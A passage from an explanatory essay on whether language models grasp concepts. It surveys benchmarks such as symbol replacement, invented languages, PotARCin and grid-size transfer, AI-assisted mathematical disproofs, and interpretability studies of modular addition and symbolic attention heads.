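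The researchers give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, in reply to the worry that the tasks may be too hard for people as well. The rhyme of "soft" with "out" is convincing, because it is hard to imagine a person explaining ABAB correctly and then seriously offering that rhyme. However, the researchers picked these examples to make their point. The examples show that models make some errors very unlike human ones, but not how many of the errors behind the 0.55 and the 0.40 were of that kind.

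A human baseline would help a great deal in interpreting the models' 27% error rate. That rate would be unremarkable if people who had defined the concepts correctly misclassified 25% of the same examples, but the objection would be much weaker if they misclassified only 3%.

The framework itself also has a flaw, because it gives each person or model a single fixed interpretation and so leaves no room for slips. Someone who knows the rule for haiku but miscounts the syllables in "refrigerator" will reject a valid poem. On a strict reading of the framework, this person's f differs from f*, though we would say that they had miscounted. English speakers disagree on whether "fire" has one syllable or two, so very few of them could match f* on every poem.

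Models may be especially prone to slips with haiku and slant rhyme. Both depend on sound, which a model has to learn about indirectly because its tokens don't encode it. *Deflating Deflationism* attributes some model failures to the conversion of text into tokens, rather than to any limit on what a model can think.

### Newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies have used different tests, so they don't show what results the same experiment would give now. But several of them also compare what models can state with what they can do.

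The best current models follow a definition very well when the prompt supplies it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 items that give a familiar term an unusual meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. This task is easier than judging sonnets because the model doesn't have to recall the definition and the rule may take only one step to apply.

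*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found that models still had trouble with longer calculations that used an unfamiliar rule. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to reason about worlds with invented physical laws, and none of their 15 attempts met all the criteria. Typically, a model correctly named the rule as an exponential decay per second, but then calculated its answer with a relation from ordinary physics. The students who recite Newton's first law similarly fall back on what usually works.

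Similar gaps appear when models reason about mental states. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use them to predict or judge what the characters did. The gap was partly recoverable, so the model may have had some ability it wasn't using. On grid puzzles, five recent models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, *PotARCin*, 2026).

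In the closest successor to the 2025 experiment, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, contradict themselves. The models had to produce something and then judge it, using 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it judged its own examples of a concept and 0.69 when it judged its own non-examples. That is much better than GPT-4o did in 2025, although the concepts and prompts were different and o3-mini had already done better still. But GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on the same test.

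Mancoridis and Hitzig also looked at medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that a model's answer was mistaken. The more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of these mistakes. The comparison covered only ten models, so the link may not hold more widely, but it shouldn't be very surprising. Someone who firmly believes that haiku follow a 5-8-5 pattern will consistently write 5-8-5 poems and approve of them.

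### A missing concept or a different one?

The January 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, including animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. It adds that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

If the talk is right about the patterns, short exams written for people are unreliable tests of models, because exam writers chose the questions with human mistakes in mind. But a model may make unfamiliar mistakes for reasons other than lacking the concept.

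Someone who learned English entirely from books might insist that "love" rhymes with "move" and that "blue" doesn't rhyme with "through". They may know exactly what a rhyme is and be wrong only about how the words sound. But native speakers wouldn't make these mistakes, so a tester who had met only native speakers might conclude that this person didn't know what a rhyme was. A language model is in a somewhat similar position, since it too has learned about most words from text.

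The model that counts tokens has a different concept of haiku from ours, because it applies the 5-7-5 pattern to tokens instead of syllables. Once we know this, we can predict which good poems it will reject and which bad ones it will accept. If no rule predicted a model's answers better than a list of the examples it had seen, we would have much more reason to say that it had no concept of haiku.

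*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) proposes a standard of competence that doesn't depend on resembling people. A model's answers must respond to changes in relevant details but not irrelevant ones. The paper tested 13 models on applying legal rules, and telling them to hurry didn't reliably reproduce the effect of time pressure on people. This difference is hardly a defect, because an instruction to hurry needn't reduce a model's resources.

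The kind of error can also matter more than the number. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right 83% of the time. The other uses the formula d = ½gt² and is right only 76% of the time, because the formula ignores air resistance. They use the example to ask whether performance is understanding itself or only evidence of it. A tester who sees only the answers could still learn something from the mistakes. The formula's errors should grow as air resistance becomes more important, while the table has no answer for any time that isn't in it.

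Some evidence suggests that models group abstract tasks differently from the people who design them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles for ConceptARC's sixteen concepts. A person who hadn't seen the labels matched 96.75% of the puzzles to the intended concept. But the models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or removal, and less by concepts such as "inside". A puzzle about moving shapes out of a box would tend to be grouped with other puzzles about moving things. This grouping is sensible, and it doesn't rule out a less prominent one by "inside".

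Models also differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give for these words with those that people give. The match was poor, and asking the models for the first things an ordinary person would think of improved it only slightly for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and hardly at all for GPT-5.4. But a poor match is weak evidence of a different concept, because two people can associate very different things with "justice" and still agree about which verdicts are just.

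By these standards, GPT-4o probably had roughly our concept of rhyme but couldn't rely on it while writing, since it rhymed "soft" with "out" but rejected the pair when it had to judge it. DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to have had different concepts, because it was often wrong but rarely inconsistent. A tester could look for a simple rule that fits its wrong classifications of, say, slant rhyme, and then see whether the rule predicts its answers to new examples. If it did, R1 would have a concept close to ours but not the same. If no rule fitted and the errors disappeared when R1 had more time or a clearer prompt, they would probably be slips. If they persisted, they would be the best evidence that R1 lacked the concept.

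Even if a model consistently applies a different concept, that concept can be wrong for the task. A poetry magazine that used the token-counting model to screen haiku would wrongly reject the poem about the refrigerator.

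## Tests that are harder to pass without the concept

One haiku about a refrigerator is enough to catch a model that counts tokens, but only a tester who suspected that mistake would think to use it. Nobody can list every wrong rule a model might follow, so researchers have designed tests that catch many of them at once. Some tests change something that a solver with the concept could ignore. Others ask for something that no solver could have stored. Each such test lowers the false-pass rate for some kinds of solver but not others.

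### New symbols for an old rule

A person who understands binary addition can still do it, perhaps slowly, if someone writes A for 0 and B for 1. A model that has only memorised facts about the digits can't. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, built a test on this difference. They first measure a model's accuracy on rule-based tasks with the usual symbols, which they call Γ. They then replace the symbols throughout and measure the accuracy again, which gives Γ_M. The difference is their memory dependence score:

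Δ = Γ − Γ_M

A model that scored 80% with the usual symbols and 50% with the new ones would have a Δ of 0.30. A model that relied only on the rule should have a Δ near zero.

Ma and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Most lost far more accuracy when the symbols for numbers changed than when the signs for operations did. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B lost 42 percentage points when the number symbols changed and 11 when the operation signs did. The researchers also trained a smaller Llama model on tasks with replaced symbols. Its accuracy on a task about operations on bits rose from 13% to 60% when the training used the same replacement, but it made no similar gain on a task with a different replacement. They conclude that the model had mostly memorised the replacement.

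Δ is hard to interpret without the scores behind it. A model that gets everything wrong has a Δ of zero, the same as a perfect model, so Ma and colleagues also require a high Γ before they count a low Δ as a sign of abstraction. Δ can also rise as a model improves. If a model goes from 30% to 60% with the usual symbols and from 10% to 20% with the new ones, it doubles its accuracy on both, but its Δ rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Ma and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised Δ, and they suggest that it may strengthen a model's reliance on particular symbols. In some cases, Δ may have risen only because higher accuracy with the usual symbols left room for a larger drop. Γ_M, the score with the new symbols, is a better guide to whether the model can apply the rule to them.

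New symbols also add work, because the solver has to remember what each one stands for while the rule is written in the old ones. Undergraduates with a background in computer science scored 97% on the bit task with replaced symbols, but only 47% on a harder task about strings of characters. As with the reordered alphabet, a solver can score low and still have the concept.

Even a high score on a test with new symbols rules out only the wrong rules that depend on the symbols. On ConceptARC, Claude's rule about the second smallest digit would fail if the colour codes changed, but its rule about the density of stacked shapes would work the same way in any colours.

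### Languages that nobody speaks

Zimmerman and colleagues invented the material as well as the symbols. They gave models a plain-English description of how a made-up language works, with no sample sentences to copy. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so a system that relied on which letters and words usually occur together would assign the right output a very low probability. The team also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

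The researchers ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, and a base version of Llama 3, which is the closest of these to a pure text predictor.

One task used pairs of letters that hardly ever occur in English. In the first condition, the model received a list of the pairs but had to write an ordinary English story. In the second, it received the same pairs, described as the building blocks of a new language, and had to write a story in that language. A model that only repeated text from its prompt should use the pairs about equally often in both conditions. In GPT-4o's typical story, the pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57% in the second. Llama hardly used them in either.

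In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending -qw, to each main verb. When also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, every model chose less closely related verbs. This shows some control over meaning, because the models were working against the usual pattern in English, where verbs that appear close together have related meanings.

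The hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems. In one, -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the other, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a solver that copies an ending changes the tense. Each answer had to satisfy about fifteen such constraints at once. A harder version had about seventeen and required an answer made mostly of numbers and punctuation, sharing no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a match with the answer key, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 on this version, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes matched an answer key exactly.

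Zimmerman and colleagues present these results as refuting the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. They test a strong version of the claim, that word associations and other surface patterns explain everything a model produces. To refute it, they need only some outputs that such patterns can't explain. Qwen's exact translations are very good candidates, since almost any surface pattern in English would have led Qwen to different translations.

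The refutation is narrower than the slogan, though. The evidence against the parrot claim was weakest for Llama, the model it fits most naturally. Llama changed its verbs as instructed and beat random strings on the easier translation, but a critic could still hold that text prediction alone produces something close to a parrot and that later training adds the rest.

The translations are also better evidence that a solver can combine rules than that it has any particular concept. A solver can get the tense right by matching the word "past" in one description with the word "past" in the other, without any idea of time. That still takes abstraction, because the solver has to combine two mappings it has never seen together, but Zimmerman and colleagues say they are not claiming humanlike understanding. The tasks also don't address Bender and Koller's argument that meaning requires a link to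 things outside language, since they all stay inside language.

### The same rule on a larger grid

A rule such as "remove the top and bottom objects" doesn't depend on grid size, so a solver that has the rule should be able to use it on grids of any size. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, using programs that generate fresh examples of ARC-style rules. They trained three small models on 123 rules, using either small grids, up to fifteen by fifteen cells, or large ones, above sixteen by sixteen. Then they tested the models on new grids of both sizes. The table shows the percentage of grids each model got exactly right.

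| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

Part of the drop from the first column to the second could be because larger grids have more cells to get wrong. Comparing the two columns for large test grids controls for this. Qwen3-1.7B solved 65% of the large grids after training on large ones but only 24.3% after training on small ones, so most of what it had learned from small grids did not carry over.

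It is less clear that the models failed to carry over the rule. Training on large grids also teaches a model to read and write long sequences of digits, which is a separate skill. The results in the other direction suggest that this skill matters. When models trained on large grids moved to small ones, two of them lost 14 and 6 points, and T5Gemma did better on the small grids than on the large ones. If the models had learned rules tied to one grid size, their scores should have collapsed in this direction too. Nishat and colleagues say that their results do not establish an absence of abstract reasoning.

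Asking a model for programs could separate the two explanations. When Qwen1.5-MoE wrote a program for the rule instead of drawing the answer, its accuracy rose from 33.7% to 59.0%, in an experiment where the grid size didn't change. A program can run on a grid of any size, so a tester could train a model on small grids, ask it for programs and run them on large ones. If the programs worked, the model would have learned the rule but lost track of its position when drawing the larger grids. These models are very small, however, so the percentages are weak evidence of how leading models would do.

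### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule can normally do more with it than answer one kind of question. The PotARCin benchmark, by Beger and colleagues, applies this idea to ARC puzzles, and takes its name and much of its method from the research on potemkins. That research used definitions as keystones, whereas PotARCin requires success on every task. A model sees a puzzle's worked pairs and, in separate conversations, has to use the rule in five ways. For the top-and-bottom puzzle, they would be:

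1. Define the rule by writing a Python program that removes the top and bottom objects from any suitable grid.
2. Classify five new pairs of grids according to whether they follow the rule.
3. Generate a new pair that follows it.
4. Edit a pair that breaks the rule so that it follows it, without changing too much.
5. Invert the rule, by starting from a right-hand grid and drawing a left-hand grid that would lead to it.

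The tasks differ in how hard they are to pass by luck or by a shortcut. The inversion task accepts any grid that works, so a model could pass by adding one dot above the objects it was given and another below them. In the definition task, the model's program has to work on about 300 generated examples as well as the original ones. A program that chose objects by size or colour code would soon remove the wrong ones, so this task is good at exposing unintended rules. The classification task requires the model to judge all five pairs correctly.

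Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC, twice each. The calculation below the table explains its last column.

| Model | Ordinary answer grid right | All five tasks right | Expected if the five were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
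| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The drop from the first column to the second looks alarming, but much of it is arithmetic. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tasks between 73.6% and 85.1% of the time, which is not far from its 84.2% on ordinary grids. If its passes were independent, the chance of passing all five would be

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.34

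At the other extreme, if GPT-5.4 passed the other four tasks whenever it passed the hardest one, it would pass all five 73.6% of the time. Its actual rate, 46.6%, lies between these two figures. It was more likely to pass one task on a puzzle if it passed the others, as we would expect if some puzzles are easier or if finding the rule helps with every task. But it often passed some of the tasks on a puzzle and failed others.

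Occasional slips would produce the same pattern. To find out whether varied tasks reveal anything more, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and ran each task ten more times. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it did each of the five tasks once, compared with 20.2% when it did a single task five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it almost disappears when the generating task is excluded (15.0% and 14.4%). Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like unreliability that repeating a single task would also have revealed. The check probably understates the value of varied tasks, because it left out every puzzle on which GPT-5.4 had initially failed any of the five.

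The change in the models' ranking is better evidence that the five tasks measure something that ordinary grids don't. Kimi did worse than MiniMax on ordinary grids but passed all five tasks almost twice as often. It also roughly matched Claude on the five tasks, although Claude had beaten it by 24 points on ordinary grids.

### Contradicting a correct definition

Because the definition is a program, Beger and colleagues could run it and compare its output with the model's other answers. They included only programs that had solved the worked pairs and the original test. These programs agreed with 99.1% of the model's correct answers on other tasks, but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. Beger and colleagues conclude that models frequently contradict a rule they have stated correctly.

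The 21.1% is not very surprising, because a program that is right about a case has to disagree with a wrong answer to it. In the few cases where they agreed, the program probably departed from the designers' rule on unfamiliar grids, or the answer broke some other requirement. The comparison does rule out the possibility that the wrong answers came from the model consistently applying a mistaken rule that it had also written into its program.

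From the counts that Beger and colleagues report, only about 9% of the answers that accompanied a correct program were wrong, and about 7% contradicted the program. These percentages count each judgment about a pair as one answer. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote, the models contradicted a correct program in about 20% of answers, though this figure comes from far fewer cases.

The models also did the other tasks without seeing their own programs. Each conversation started over from the worked pairs, so a model might have found the intended rule in one conversation and a different rule in another, as o3 often did on ConceptARC. A tester could distinguish this failure to settle on a rule from misapplying a known rule by showing the model its own correct program before the other tasks.

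GPT-5.4's programs were much more reliable than its other answers. The team drew ten new versions of the tasks for the 20 puzzles GPT-5.4 had passed, and it failed at least one version for 15 of the puzzles. Its programs never failed, even on thousands of extra grids. A programmer can write a correct program and still make mistakes when working through it by hand. If GPT-5.4's mistakes are of this kind, they are poor evidence that it lacks the rule.

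### New puzzles and missing human scores

The public puzzles were probably in the models' training data. On the 50 new ones, the models solved 17% to 64% of ordinary grids but passed all five tasks in only 1% to 8% of attempts. Definition was the hardest task, with success rates from 6% to 25%, which largely explains why so few attempts passed all five. Most of the failed programs ran properly but implemented the wrong rule, so the models often hadn't found the general rule. Claude got 64% of the ordinary grids right but only 25% of the definitions, which suggests that many of its correct grids came from a rule that was too narrow or that it couldn't put into code.

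Whether a model's rule is too narrow depends on how far the designers meant the puzzle's rule to extend. In one of the public puzzles, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. An earlier collection of puzzle generators extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When Beger and colleagues ran the models' programs on the broader versions of the puzzles from that collection, accuracy fell to about 3%. They reasonably left these versions out of the main test, because a solver could not have guessed them from the worked pairs.

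No one gave the five tasks to people. The team showed each new puzzle to at least one colleague who hadn't written it, and kept it if someone produced the right grid. This shows that at least one person could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way, but many people who can do that couldn't write a Python program for the rule. People might also miss some of the wrong pairs in the classification task. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed, and some of those answers may fit another rule that the worked pairs allow. Without human scores, we can't say whether passing all five tasks 8% of the time is far below what people would score.

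The models also ran at low reasoning settings to keep down the cost of so many tests. This probably matters a good deal, because Claude's success on all five tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8% on the public puzzles when the team switched off its reasoning. The team did not test how much the success rate would have risen with more reasoning.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In all of these tests, the designers already know the answers or have a program that can produce them, so a later model may have trained on copies. An unsolved problem avoids this because there is no known answer to copy. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that the conjecture is about how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly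 one unit apart. Erdős thought that a kind of square grid was close to the best arrangement, which would mean that the number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points, n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. In a version of the proof that mathematicians later simplified, ε is about 6 × 10^−38. Even an ε this small refutes the conjecture, because it doesn't shrink as n grows.

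The proof starts from a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space with many complex coordinates. Some steps between lattice points must have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. The proof takes the lattice points inside a large region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which turns them into points in the plane. Any two that were one such step apart are now exactly one unit apart. The difficulty is finding lattices with enough of these steps. The model got them from number fields, number systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions.

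*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the ingredients to earlier work. Erdős's grid corresponds to one fixed number field, and the paper describes the model's use of fields of ever higher degree as the number of points grew as new. The model's recorded reasoning includes the idea that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, which might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

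It matters little to the question of concepts that the proof used familiar tools, because a student who proves a new theorem with such tools still has to understand them. The model had to draw the right inferences about number fields through a long argument and combine them with ideas from geometry in a way that nobody had written down. These are two of the criteria that philosophers have proposed for having a concept, and it is very hard to see how a system without some grasp of these concepts could meet them by luck. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption*, OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this success was selected from several attempts. Such selection would be a serious problem for a multiple-choice test, where a high score could be luck. It is much less of a problem here, because no realistic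 number of attempts would produce a correct proof of this length by chance. However, we can't infer from this proof how often the model succeeds.

A later case gives some idea of how reliable such results are. After the unit distance result, mathematicians disproved the related sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that any large finite set of numbers must have either nearly as many different sums or nearly as many different products as possible. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, had GPT-5.5 Pro propose a plan, write a proof and review it. The model produced a correct disproof in seven of eight independent trials, and in the eighth it identified a gap in its own argument. The seven proofs used different constructions, which makes it less likely that the model was reproducing a single memorized one.

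### A formula as the only evidence

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July 2026, is harder to interpret. The conjecture is that if a function built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, in a sense that a simple calculation can check, then it can be reversed as a whole (Terence Tao, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on the blog What's new). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed by computer that a particular function with three variables is a counterexample. They report that Levent Alpöge announced the function and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the function.

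Checking the function is easy, as the mathematician John Baez (2026) points out. The determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is −2 everywhere, so it is reversible near each point. But it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so someone who knows only the result can't tell which one it came from.

A program without the concept of reversibility could in principle find a formula like this by blind search. Tao thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find it, which makes some grasp of the mathematics a much better explanation. Still, the formula doesn't show which ideas led to it, whereas a proof sets out at least some of the inferences its author can make. To use a counterexample as evidence that a model has a concept, we would also want to see the model's working, or its answers to questions about why the counterexample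 works.

### Why new theorems can coexist with failed puzzles

Some language models can settle open problems in mathematics while others fail to repair a grid of coloured squares, partly because the two kinds of result measure different things. A mathematician using a model needs only one success and can discard any number of failures, while PotARCin counts a puzzle as failed after one mistake in five tasks. A model that passed each task 80% of the time would get a poor combined score but could still be very useful to someone able to recognise its successes.

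The systems also worked under very different conditions. Huang's system averaged about 132,000 reasoning tokens per trial and had a separate stage for reviewing the proof. Beger and colleagues generally used low reasoning settings and took the first answer. They also tested different models from the ones that produced the mathematical results, so the contrast isn't between two abilities of a single system.

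A mathematical problem has exact definitions, and a proof is right or wrong whatever its author intended. In an ARC puzzle, by contrast, the solver has to guess, usually from rows of digits, which of several possible rules the designers meant. Skill with number fields gives little help with reading the digits or guessing the rule. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is therefore not evidence that a model can reliably apply "inside" to a new grid, and a badly edited grid is not evidence that the model doesn't understand number fields.

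A more informative comparison would give the same model both tasks, with as much time to reason and check its work on the puzzles as on the proof. If a fifth of its answers to new puzzles still contradicted its own correct programs, lack of time would no longer be a plausible explanation.

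## What looking inside the model adds

More time and a chance to check its work might stop a model from contradicting its own programs, but its answers still wouldn't reveal how it reached them. Block's machine with its enormous list was meant to show that two systems can give the same answers by very different means. Language models are unusual among test-takers because anyone with a copy of one can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and rerun the rest of the computation.

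### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers often start by training a simple program, called a probe, to read some property from the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along. For example, after the model processes a sentence about a cup and a box, a probe might be able to tell from this activity whether the cup is inside the box. That would show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

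To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene. They can delete the information, or replace it with activity recorded on a different problem, and see whether the answer changes as it should. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used deletion on a language model and found that the model did not necessarily rely on a property to predict words just because a probe could detect it. Similarly, detectors could find "vertical" in Lovering and Pavlick's image networks, but deleting it barely affected the networks' labels.

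When Lovering and Pavlick deleted a concept more thoroughly, the networks got worse at all the concepts, including those the deletion was supposed to spare. Damage to a network usually makes its answers worse, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. An intervention is much more convincing if it produces a particular new answer the researchers predicted.

### A network that adds by turning dials

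The clearest case is the small network that learned modular addition, which memorised its training sums before it found a general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out that method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn and 13 hours, so the answer is 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

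The method works like a set of dials with 113 marks each. On one of them, every unit moves the pointer 14 marks:

1. The network converts the first number into a position. For 55, the pointer moves 14 × 55 = 770 marks, which is six full turns and 92 marks, so it stops at mark 92.
2. It turns the pointer further for the second number. For 71, this comes to another 90 marks after full turns, which takes the pointer past the top of the dial to mark 69.
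3. It compares the pointer with the position of every possible answer. The number 13 also belongs at mark 69, so it gets the highest score.

The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of an angle. If the pointer moves *k* marks per unit, the angle for the number *a* is *wa*, where w = 2πk/113. The network can then combine two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

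A similar formula gives the sine. Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

One dial isn't enough, because 21 is only one mark from 13 and would score 0.998, almost the same as 13's score of 1. The network therefore uses five dials and combines their scores. Each unit moves the pointer 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks, depending on the dial. If all five count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 only about 1.4.

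Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by changing the network. Of the 512 units in its main processing layer, 433 closely followed a formula involving a single dial. When they replaced those units' values with the formula's, the network's accuracy didn't change. The network did considerably worse when they removed any of the five dials from its final scores. When they removed everything except the dials, its loss, a measure of error, fell by 70%, apparently because the other components had been adding noise.

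This is very strong evidence that the network uses a general method, although its correct answers on thousands of sums it had never seen had already ruled out pure memorisation. The inspection also showed which method it had learned and when. The dials developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the score on new sums stayed low. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later theory in which the memorised answers and the general method compete. That theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the general method loses it after further training on too few examples.

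Other networks add differently. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on this task use one of two methods, named "Clock" and "Pizza". Few people would add in either way, but rejecting a method for that reason when it works on every pair of numbers would be mechanistic chauvinism.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as moving from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That seems fair for addition on a 113-hour clock. But the network cannot take 200 as an input or switch to a 12-hour clock, so its grasp of addition is much narrower than a schoolchild's.

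### Symbols in a large language model

A large language model has too many parts for this kind of complete account, so researchers usually trace a single ability. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model completes the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments. Meta's Llama3-70B was given two complete examples made of random words and an unfinished third, which it completed correctly 95% of the time.

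The researchers looked for the mechanism among the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. They proposed that three kinds of head work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads** compare the words within each example and label the last one by its role, A or B, whatever the word is.
- **Symbolic induction heads** use the labels from the finished examples to predict the role of the missing word.
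- **Retrieval heads** look up which word has that role in the unfinished example.

To test this, they copied activity from one prompt into another. In a simplified version, with syllables instead of random words and one example instead of two, the first prompt might be "ga ti ga, wo fe", where the pattern is ABA and the answer is "wo". The second might be "ti ga ga, fe wo", where the pattern is ABB and the answer is again "wo". If the activity copied from the second prompt into the first carried only the answer, the model would still favour "wo". If it carried the role B, the model would shift towards "fe", which is the answer to neither prompt.

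The model did shift towards the new answer, and the heads responsible were in the expected order and places. When the team switched off the most important heads of each kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers didn't do this until almost all of them were off. The comparison with these other heads is less impressive than the first result, because the team had picked them for having the least effect when copied, and some may do very little on any prompt like this.

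The copying experiment is good evidence that Llama3-70B represents a word's role and uses it to choose an answer. But the labels weren't perfectly abstract, since the first two kinds of head also carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models reason better about some content than other content, and that people's brains may do something similar. The copying experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The study also covered only one model and one simple task, and a mechanism for noticing which word repeats is little evidence of how the model handles "inside".

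### The same score from two mechanisms

Small networks trained on these patterns can get equal scores while working differently inside. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied how much a word's identity revealed about its role. In one condition, any word could play either role. In another, half the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A network could then recognise the pattern from the third word of the example alone, without comparing words, because an A word in that place always meant ABA.

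Both kinds of network scored close to 100% on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. Li and Webb then averaged the activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and swapped one average for the other during a test. If a network stored the pattern there independently of the words, it should finish the new example with the opposite pattern. The swap changed 98% of answers this way in networks trained with unrestricted words, and almost none in networks trained with fully restricted words.

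A behavioural test could also expose the shortcut. Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 fully restricted words failed when the A words and B words exchanged roles. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed despite the same restriction, perhaps because learning the pattern was easier than learning the role of every word. Looking inside the networks would have given a tester good reason to try this exchange, which someone who had seen only the scores might not have thought of.

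A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that works. With 100 unrestricted words, networks could solve new prompts, but the swap reversed only 5% of their answers. After much longer training, the swap began to work. Li and Webb conclude that these networks started with a solution that didn't use symbols. But the networks may instead have stored the pattern in a form that swapping averages couldn't change.

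Li and Webb's small networks developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama3-70B did, but applied the pattern differently. A simpler type of network with no attention heads also learned the task, and the swap worked on it every time. This counts against the idea that only one kind of network can learn such a rule, though nobody yet knows how the simpler network performs the task.

### A concept that the answers may not depend on

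"Antonym" is a richer relation than "repeats the second word", and a solver should recognise it in an English word list, a French word list or a multiple-choice question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for representations that stay the same across such formats. They gave four Llama and Qwen models prompts about seven relations, including antonyms, categories and causes, each in three formats.

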